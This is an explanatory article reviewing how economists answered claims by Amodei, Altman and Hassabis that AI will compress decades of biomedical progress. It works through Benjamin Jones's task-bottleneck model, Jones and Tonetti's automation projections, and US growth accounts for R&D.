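# Economists' responses to AI developers' claims of compressed scientific progress

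## What AI developers claimed and what economists were answering

Since 2024 the heads of several AI companies have predicted that advanced AI will compress decades of scientific and medical progress into a few years. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed prediction in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have made similar but less specific claims. Economists who replied pointed out that progress also depends on experiments, clinical trials, regulators, institutions and habits, none of which speeds up just because AI has made thinking easier.

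### Amodei's argument

The forecast depends on what Amodei calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and operate laboratory equipment or robots although it has no body. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

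Amodei's "5 to 10 years" begins only when such a system exists. He wrote in 2024 that this could happen as early as 2026 or could take much longer, and then set the question aside. If it happened in 2026, the period would end between 2031 and 2036, which fits his remark that the results might be here 7 to 12 years after he wrote.

Amodei thinks of powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs them and invents new methods, and he complains that people keep mistaking this for a claim about data analysis. He thinks a tiny number of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. If powerful AI raised the rate to ten a year,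 biologists would have in 5 to 10 years the 50 to 100 discoveries he would otherwise expect in 50 to 100 years.

Both inputs are Amodei's own estimates, which he hedges with "perhaps" and "arguably". To get the full tenfold speedup, he also assumes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries instead account for exactly half of progress and nothing else speeds up, the overall pace is 5.5 times the old one (10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), and a decade holds 55 years of progress instead of 100. Much of what economists dispute concerns the steps between a new technique and a treated patient.

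He gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence could raise the discovery rate tenfold or more:

- Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which looks more like skill than like luck in a long random search.
- Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
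- The successful projects were often scrappy efforts or afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to have counted for more than money.

He adds that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a proof of principle in one narrow area.

These readings of the history are reasonable, but others fit too. Scientists who succeed once tend to get more money and better laboratories afterwards, so repeated success need not reflect talent alone. Amodei also says that some discoveries were delayed for years because other scientists would not back them, and he mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines. That delay was a failure of persuasion and funding. A million AI researchers might avoid such delays by trying many unpopular ideas, but someone would still have to pay for the experiments.

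Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because of waiting times. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and expensive laboratory facilities need designing and building. Researchers also learn things from each round of experiments that they could not have deduced beforehand, so some rounds have to happen in sequence. On Amodei's view, AI can enormously raise throughput (the number of projects finished each year) by running projects side by side, but latency (the time one project takes from start to finish) has a floor. This explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are the same hundredfold speed. If a round of experiments takes, say, six months, ten years have room for twenty rounds and one year for only two.

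Amodei predicts a "compressed 21st century", a period of 5 to 10 years in which medicine prevents or treats nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevents Alzheimer's, cures most mental illness and doubles the human lifespan to 150. He says he did not use a rigorous method to produce this list. Some of the items follow past trends, but only loosely. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for a few decades; at that pace they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. For lifespan, he extends the 20th century's rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75, but concedes that this rise came largely from preventing early deaths, mostly in childhood. He also concedes that nobody may be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years whether lifespan has doubled.

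### What limits intelligence

Amodei took his framework from economics. Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more useful, as planes and pilots do. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, because planes are the bottleneck. He proposes applying the same reasoning to intelligence by asking how much faster a task would go if intelligence increased and everything else stayed the same. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence.

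Economists usually track technological progress by total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery's workers reorganise their work and bake 440 loaves instead of 400 in the same hours with the same oven, the bakery's total factor productivity has risen by 10%. Amodei instead measures progress by how many years human biologists would have needed to achieve it without AI, a figure no statistical office publishes. He does mention the economists' measure in a footnote, where he reports the view that an extra half a percentage point or one point of productivity growth a year would transform the projected finances of Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes for older people, and adds that AI could bring much more.

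His list of the things that limit intelligence, or that intelligence needs beside it, has five entries:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people run at their own pace, and experiments often have to build on earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Superhuman intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
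- Complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints. These include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation that erases information needs some minimum of energy.

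Amodei expects these limits, except for physical laws, to bind tightly at first and then loosen as intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. AI might devise laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or build instruments that collect missing data. It might also improve the clinical trial system, help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or make some trials unnecessary. He also thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect on the rest of science.

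Amodei already discusses bottlenecks, so economists who raise them differ from him mainly over how long they last. The economist Tyler Cowen replied the same month in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. He quoted the passage about pilots and planes and added two sentences. Cowen agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because he regards human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as more binding than Amodei does. He gave no figure, so his reply is consistent with a compressed century that takes either 20 or 60 years.

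Cowen chose the constraint on the list that AI seems least able to get around. A better instrument can solve a shortage of data, but a better design for clinical trials changes nothing until a legislature or an agency adopts it, and the people there work at their usual speed. Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload" the system of drug regulation. He estimated that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, most of a 5-to-10-year window. At that pace, only candidates from the first two or three years would reach patients by the end of the ten years, although Amodei expects highly effective drugs to get through much faster.

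Amodei wrote his forecast with economists in mind. He placed it between the extremes of a "Singularity" that transforms the world in days and the belief that real-world data and social factors limit progress so much that superhuman intelligence would add very little. In a footnote, he links the second view to Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom he calls careful thinkers. He says they have raised it as a serious concern, though he doubts they fully hold it, and that the view isn't crazy. In another footnote, he names the closest economic research he knows of, which studies general purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are used in almost every industry, and the "intangible investments" that complement them, such as retraining staff and reorganising work.

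Yglesias read a draft, and Amodei credits him with the point that new medicines, once developed, generally do come into use. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson also read a draft. Amodei suspects that an economy is too complex for anyone to manage centrally, however intelligent they are, but he records Brynjolfsson's objection that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

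### Altman, OpenAI and Hassabis

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the essays *Three Observations* in February 2025 and *The Gentle Singularity* that June. OpenAI published its own forecast, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), in November. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, has made his claims in interviews. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* summarised his April 2025 interview with 60 Minutes, and Fortune (2026) reported later remarks.

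| Source | Mechanism | Date | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | AI runs biological research; major discoveries come ten times as often | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Powerful AI exists |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | Intelligence keeps getting cheaper; no step specific to medicine | 2035 for universal access to "unlimited genius"; none for curing disease | Three trends continue |
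| Altman, June 2025 | AI speeds up AI research; robots build robots | 2026 for novel insights, 2027 for useful robots; none for a decade's research in a year | "If we can" |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Faster drug development and materials science, without detail | 2026 for very small discoveries, 2028 and after for more significant ones | OpenAI could be wrong |
| Hassabis, in CBS News and Fortune | Computer simulation replaces laboratory work in drug discovery | The end of disease perhaps within reach in about a decade | "Maybe" |

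Altman's line about doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month" is conditional, and the sentences before it concern AI research (better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware) rather than medicine. Much of that work happens on computers, where fewer of Amodei's five limits apply, so a large speed-up there would be weak evidence of how soon a cancer drug will reach patients.

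Altman also names far fewer limits. He calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limiters on human progress, and thinks that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He suggests that by 2035 people may be solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. Amodei, however, uses high-energy physics as an example of a problem that intelligence cannot solve without more data.

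Altman and Amodei also seem to disagree about the returns to intelligence. Amodei expects decreasing marginal returns. In *Three Observations*, Altman treats a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources required. He also asserts that the social and economic value of those steps grows faster than exponentially. Together these claims imply that value eventually outgrows spending, and Altman accordingly sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. He supports his claim about falling prices by citing a drop of about 150 times in the price per token (a small chunk of text) between early 2023 and mid-2024. He offers no comparable evidence for the claim about value, which matters most to an economist. He allows that the effects will be uneven and that some industries will change very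 little.

OpenAI's November forecast is the most modest of the group and the easiest to check. It gives dates for discoveries but makes no predictions about cures. OpenAI also expects daily life to stay surprisingly constant because "the way we live has a lot of inertia", a point that an economist who studies how technologies spread might also make.

Hassabis told 60 Minutes that designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the time to months or even weeks. By February 2026, according to Fortune, he believed that moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench into computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where he is trying this, then had cancer drugs in preclinical testing and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. A company that designs a drug in weeks can still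 face years of trials in people, which the simulation he describes doesn't shorten. Reports also differ on how confident he is about curing disease. CBS News reported that he believes the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, while VentureBeat quotes him from the same programme as saying "one day maybe we can cure all disease".

### Whether the clock has started

Amodei's prediction has no fixed end date because its 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists, and Anthropic does not appear to have declared that it does. In January 2026, when he wrote about the dangers of the same technology in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he expected the country of geniuses within a year or two. In June he thought it likely if scaling laws, the regular gains that AI models make from more computing power, held for "only a year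 or two longer". The expected wait had not shortened in five months, though that may not mean much with estimates this rough. Counting from June, powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038.

His later statements are less clear about when the period starts. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He also wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". That wording counts from the present and drops the starting condition, as if the period had already begun or were about to. Near the start of his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another.

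That covers a good part of the 2024 definition. The definition also calls for autonomy over long tasks, and the best public evidence of that comes from a competitor, OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Because it needs people to define and direct its work, it is still some way from Amodei's virtual biologist. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

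In a September essay, Amodei calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Amodei had disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. A two-year delay across the whole industry would move the end of his window for the compressed century from 2038 to about 2040.

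## Economic models of research: how far greater intelligence speeds it up

Amodei proposed thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence but gave no formula for calculating them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, supplied one in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He quotes Amodei's passage at the head of the paper and responds with a model of how research tasks combine. In his main example, progress would be 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive but did only the research tasks they do today. For the tenfold speedup that Amodei predicts for biology, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however intelligent it was.

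### Tasks, machines and bottlenecks

Jones divides research into tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for instance, scientists identify the mutation that drives a tumour, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it with few side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Let Z be the outcome they want to improve, such as survival with that cancer. Jones writes its rate of improvement as

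dZ/dt = ζ Z^φ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

Here r(j) is the output of task j, and the integral runs over all the tasks in the field. The constant ζ sets the overall scale, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as it goes on. The bracket, with the power outside it, is a kind of average of the outputs of all the tasks. People can do any task in the model. Machines can do some, and a laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. The effect of AI then depends on three quantities:

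- The automation share, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Microscopes and centrifuges count as machines just as AI does, so γ is already well above zero.
- Machine productivity, M, is how much machines get done at those tasks for a given amount of capital, averaged over the tasks. AI can raise it by being cleverer or simply by being faster.
- The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines how far a weak task drags down the rest.

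At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so one excellent task can make up for many poor ones. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest values. Benjamin Jones (2026) said that "bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, an April talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In his example, every task starts with an output of 1 and AI raises half of them to infinity. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average rises only to 2 / (1/1 + 1/∞) = 2.

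### What infinite intelligence would buy

In the paper's main example, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs take one third of research spending, because American and OECD statistics put the labour share at around two thirds. The research budget, wages and machine prices all stay fixed. His ceilings for infinitely productive AI then come down to one expression:

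maximum speedup = 1 / u²

Here u is the share of current research spending that goes to tasks AI does not improve. If AI perfects every task machines do now and no others, u is two thirds, the share spent on people, and the maximum speedup is 1 / (2/3)² = 2.25.

A laboratory that works on one project at a time illustrates where the square comes from. It has a separate team or machine for each step and pays for all of them throughout. A project takes nine months, three for the machine steps and six for the human ones. If the machine steps become instantaneous and free, the project takes six months. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that used to pay for machines to the human steps. With 1.5 times as much money, the teams finish those steps in four months, so the project goes 2.25 times as fast as it originally did, which is 1.5 squared.

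| What AI does infinitely well | Share of spending on other tasks (u) | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| The same, plus 53% of human tasks | 0.316 | 10 |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The top row assumes that AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, because much of that third of spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot obviously replace. AI then improves one sixth of spending, and the ceiling is (6/5)² = 1.44. If AI does all of the non-labour tasks and a quarter of the human ones, people keep three quarters of the work that costs two thirds of the budget, so u is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and the ceiling is 4. For a speedup of ten, u has to fall to 1/√10, or 0.316,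 which means people can keep only 0.316 ÷ 0.667, or about 47%, of the tasks they do now.

Once AI is past that threshold, a tenfold speedup requires much less than infinite ability. Jones calculates that if AI took over 60% of human tasks, research machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, they would have to become only about ten times as productive. Both figures assume that machines already do half of all research tasks. By the same formula, machines that did everything would need to be about 4.4 times as productive as today's.

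But automating more tasks also has a limited effect. If machines took over every human task but were no more productive than they are now, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast, this time because their existing cost advantage would extend from half of the tasks to all of them. A laboratory gains almost nothing by replacing people with machines that are only slightly cheaper, however many people it replaces. Jones thinks speedups of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than tenfold ones, and expects they would still make an enormous difference in the long run.

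### How strong the bottlenecks are

These figures all depend on θ, because the exponent in the formula is 2 only when θ is −1. At θ = −1/2 the exponent is 3, so perfecting today's machine tasks would speed up progress 3.4 times, and a tenfold gain would require AI to take over 30% of human tasks. At θ = −2 the exponent is 1.5, and a tenfold gain would require AI to take over 68% of them. When θ is zero or above, the ceiling disappears.

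The main measurement comes from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who gave each scientist and inventor a citation index that took coauthors into account, then looked at how team members' indices combined to predict the impact of the team's papers and patents. The less-cited members predicted more of a team's impact than the highly cited ones. In a typical field the best fit was close to the harmonic average, and across hundreds of fields the estimate of θ was always below zero.

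Those teams consisted of people, and their citation records are very different from the tasks inside a project. If a star and a novice write a weak paper together, the novice may have held it back, or the star may have given a minor project little attention. Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that people tend to work with others of similar impact, so teams of unequal members may be unusual in other ways. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Jones acknowledges that the study varied people and not machines, and argues that the same principles apply. That seems reasonable for the sign of θ, but a value of −1 estimated over the normal range of human ability may not hold when half the team becomes a million times better.

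Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science, produces the same harmonic average. If a program spends 90% of its running time on work that a faster chip can speed up, the other 10% limits the program to running at most ten times as fast. θ must be −1 here because the steps run one after another and their times add up. Research fits that description when each step has to wait for the one before it, and fits it less well when researchers can skip a step or do more of one step and less of another.

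Jones also looks at cases where researchers became vastly better at something important. An economist would need a lifetime to invert a single large regression matrix by hand and a computer does it in a minute, but understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, but astronomers are still puzzling over dark matter. He considers AlphaFold another example, because a protein's shape is only one of the many things drug designers need to know, and an early one.

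This is good evidence against a θ of zero or above, which would have let such improvements speed up whole fields, but it doesn't show whether θ is −1, −1/2 or −2. In the San Francisco talk, Jones conceded that it is hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. Nobody knows how fast the field would have progressed without computers, either. If the easy questions were running out, statistical software may have contributed a great deal by keeping the pace steady.

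Other economists who model AI in science combine the steps differently. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search through possible combinations, and they expect its benefits to vary between fields and between stages of research. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) breaks research productivity into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests or products, and testing) and multiplies them together, so a bottleneck at any stage limits the whole process.

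Multiplying the productivity of each research stage predicts much larger gains than taking the harmonic average. If AI made idea generation ten times as productive and changed nothing else, the product would rise tenfold, while the harmonic average of four equal stages would rise only to 4 / (3 + 1/10), or 1.29 times its old level. The product has a ceiling if the stages are success rates, because no rate can exceed 100%. A forecaster who accepts that research has bottlenecks therefore still has to specify which kind, and the only direct estimate comes from citations to human teams.

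### Money, people and waiting time

The model sets no minimum time for a task. A laboratory can get more of any human task done by spending more on it, which is how six months became four in the nine-month example. If the human steps took six months however many people worked on them, a project would finish only 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could still use the spare money to run more projects side by side, and its total output would again rise 2.25 times. On this reading of the formula, total output grows by a factor of 1/u² and the speed of a single project by 1/u. With 90% of the human tasks automated, output could rise 225-fold while each project finished 15 times as fast.

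Throughput may be enough for Amodei's purposes, because he believes many of the big discoveries do not depend on one another. Where each discovery does depend on the last, a tenfold speedup would require AI to take over 85% of human tasks instead of 53%. Even 85% may be too low, because the calculation is based on budgets, and spending is a poor guide to delay. A cell culture that has to grow for three weeks costs a laboratory very little, so it barely affects the result.

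Jones justifies fixed wages and prices because research is only about 3% of the economy, too little to move them much. This assumption is safest for a single laboratory. In the case where AI can do 90% of research tasks, the whole budget goes to people at the current wage, so the field employs 50% more researchers and puts all of them on the 10% of tasks that AI cannot do. One laboratory could hire that many, but a whole field would probably have to pay more or wait years while people trained in the suddenly scarce skills.

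Holding the budget fixed, by contrast, understates the possible speedup. Progress in the model is proportional to spending, so a field that got 2.25 times as much progress from each dollar could reach a tenfold speedup by multiplying its budget by 4.4. Jones presents his results as progress per dollar, and an increase in that figure would also give governments and companies a reason to spend more on research. The model does not cover how much they could increase spending before wages rose.

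He calls all of these gains short-run because φ may reduce them later. Economists have found that sustaining both economic growth and Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes more and more research, so he expects a surge in AI ability to raise growth more at first than in the long run. Amodei's forecast partly avoids this problem because he measures progress in years of human work. If AI makes every step ten times as fast, researchers can do the same work in a tenth of the time, even if discoveries become harder to make.

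That holds only if human research effort would not have grown without AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group's response to Amodei's "country of geniuses", notes that the number of researchers has already risen a great deal. If research effort would have kept growing by 2% a year without AI, the coming century would have contained about 312 years' worth of research at today's level, and the coming decade about 11. To fit that century of research into the decade, AI would have to make research nearly 30 times faster, which by Jones's formula would mean automating about 72% of human tasks. Fitting 50 years into the decade would require research to be only about eight times faster.

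### The virtual biologist

Amodei anticipated Jones's argument a year before Jones published it. His virtual biologist "performs all the tasks biologists do". In Jones's terms, that is an automation share of 100%, at which human bottlenecks disappear. The two are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Jones himself writes that, at θ = −1, a country of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speedup only if more than half of human research tasks could not be done on a computer. They differ in their estimates of how many tasks AI will take over.

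Amodei describes an AI that designs experiments and tells technicians what to do. This adds less to the automated share of research than it seems to, because the AI automates the design but a human still does the bench work, unless the AI runs the experiment through a robot.

The non-labour third of research spending also matters more as AI replaces people. If AI took over every human task but did not improve buildings, materials or instruments, u would be one third and the ceiling would be 9, just short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up. If AI perfected half of those non-labour inputs, it would need to take over about 78% of human tasks for the ceiling to reach ten. Amodei expects AI to improve instruments, but the one-third figure covers all kinds of research, and a laboratory that uses animals and sequencing machines may well spend a larger share on non-labour inputs.

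Tools can also create work. In a comment on the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) examines spending shares and the history of particle physics. According to Jones, she shows that computers transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the important work. Jones adds that new tools may require new human tasks, which limits how far the automation share rises. This is a problem for the idea that intelligence will keep finding ways around its bottlenecks. But particle physicists did not have AI that could take on the new tasks as they appeared, so their history is weaker evidence about AI than it would be about an ordinary instrument.

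Economists can at least try to measure the automation share. Jones suggests doing so field by field with tests that AI developers already use, such as PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually graded tasks. In 2025 the best AI could do 21% of them. Today's models are much stronger, and machine-learning research happens on computers, so the figure is of little use for estimating the share in biology. Jones would also score such tests differently from exams, which use an ordinary average. As he said in the San Francisco talk, a research project can fail because of the 2% that the AI got wrong.

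He expects the largest speedups where all the work already happens on a computer, as in mathematics and software, and AI's run of mathematical results in 2026 fits this. He expects a much smaller speedup in drug development because so much of the work has to happen in a wet laboratory, where people handle cells and chemicals. Health has a further bottleneck because people depend on many organs at once. Curing cancer would add less to the human lifespan than one might hope if heart disease and dementia stayed as they are. Doubling the lifespan, as Amodei predicts, would require progress against all of them.

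### Automation that feeds on itself

Benjamin Jones treats the share of research tasks that machines do as fixed and works out how fast research would go. Amodei's argument is partly about how that share would then grow. If discoveries are mostly tools, faster discovery lets machines take over more tasks, which speeds up discovery again.

Economists had modelled such a loop before the current generation of AI existed. In a 2019 paper on AI and growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled machines gradually taking over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) write in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that, in this model, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but explosive growth is possible if AI automates both kinds of production completely. The 2019 model assumes a path for automation and does not explain how quickly it proceeds.

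The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the present in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but he expects the large gains to come late, because the vast majority of the bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links", have to be removed first. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

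That example is a little awkward for his argument, because Amodei expects powerful AI to decide which hypothesis to test. It explains why computers left a bottleneck, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI will leave one too. Physical work is harder to automate, and Charles Jones counts on robots as well as AI to do it.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives one of the essay's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19%. In Benjamin Jones's example, perfecting tasks that take half of research spending quadruples the pace of research. The first result is a one-time rise in the level of output and the second is a lasting change in the speed of research,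 but they still show how much the estimated effect of AI doing half of the work depends on how an economist combines the tasks. The summary also says that health gains from AI-based research might matter more to people than its effect on economic growth, a possibility closer to Amodei's concerns.

With Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, Charles Jones has built a model that includes the loop. The share of tasks that are automated rises as new ideas improve the machines that laboratories and firms use. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American history and projected it forward. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases the acceleration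 is slow for decades, because people still have to do the last few tasks.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. This supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic, and they warn that the numbers are preliminary.

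Critics object mainly to the pace of automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor agrees with much of Charles Jones's argument but expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links, using the Jones and Tonetti paper as the example.

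The critics have a point that the historical pace of automation may be a poor guide to powerful AI. Since 1950, machines have taken over one type of task at a time, and each type needed its own equipment and engineers. The powerful AI that Amodei describes could learn a new task without anyone building a new machine for it, at least if the task is done on a computer. Even the fastest precedent that Jones and Tonetti found in their data, the computer industry, comes from before such AI. The historical pace looks like a better guide for laboratory bench work, because someone still has to build, install and maintain the robots.

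Charles Jones's February slides set Amodei's "country of geniuses" beside a "business as usual" scenario in which AI only keeps growth at its usual 2%, as electricity and computers may have done. He believes AI will change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he does not think his models justify complacency. He argues that a change that takes 30 years instead of five can be just as large in the end.

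### Choosing questions and testing answers

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model an economy in which routine workers apply existing knowledge and geniuses create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with the distance from what is already known. While geniuses are scarce, they are best used on questions at the edges of a field rather than on those halfway between two known answers. Once AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may eventually displace routine workers altogether.

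Benjamin Jones's model counts tasks and leaves out the choice between questions. If AI frees the best human researchers to work on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, a field could benefit in ways that a measure of speed would miss. A model that includes this choice also gives some support to Amodei's view that many major discoveries could have come sooner, since cheap genius-level AI would let scientists look in many more places.

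Benjamin Jones is optimistic about that part too. Human researchers know a shrinking share of all knowledge, and their work tends to have less impact the further they move from their specialty, a penalty that has grown since the 1970s. AI has been trained on nearly everything written and can combine ideas from fields that no single person could master. Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors without knowing what lies behind them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new materials, in effect labeled many of those doors by suggesting about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known.

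In a companion essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Agrawal and Gans warn that AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper" but fail in use because of poor data or human factors, so organisations will have to run pilots and other tests to see which work. As AI makes ideas easier to produce, more of them will be waiting for those tests. A chemist with ten times as many candidate materials but the same laboratory can test only a tenth of the share she could before, and gains from the longer list only if AI is also good at choosing which to try first.

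## Growth accounts: how much research contributes to living standards

Even if AI made research several times faster, it would be unclear how much richer or healthier people would become. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, AI researchers who are not economists by profession, think AI developers overestimate this benefit. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, they argue that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research and development (R&D).

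They name Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as holding the opposite view. They find no clear argument in Amodei's essay that AI will bring high growth by spreading through the whole economy, and three of the essay's five benefits come from research (in biology, neuroscience and economics). Hassabis speaks of using research to cure all diseases and bring "radical abundance". They consider Altman more moderate because he compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he too expects the effect on science to "surpass everything else".

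Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology which automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. This is a large concession, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year. They dispute only that research would be the most valuable use of such a technology.

### The American accounts, 1988 to 2022

American labour productivity, meaning output per hour, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, credit R&D with about 0.4 points of that, or roughly a fifth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides labour productivity growth into the effects of more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, and total factor productivity, which is the remainder. Total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year, and the bureau attributes 0.2 points of this to R&D paid for by private firms. Erdil and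 Barnett add 0.2 points for public R&D, based on an academic estimate that it accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth. Extra capital explains about half of the 1.9%, and they attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The bureau's 0.2 points include only spillovers from R&D, not its direct returns, because the bureau already counts the wages and equipment that go into R&D among the economy's inputs. If a drug company develops a treatment and a competitor studies it and makes a better one, the first company's earnings are the direct return and the competitor's gain is the spillover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* warns that the total effect includes both. The bureau's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012)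 gives a rough size for the missing part, estimating that counting R&D as investment would have added 0.20 points a year to GDP growth between 1987 and 2007. With that included, R&D accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or nearly a third.

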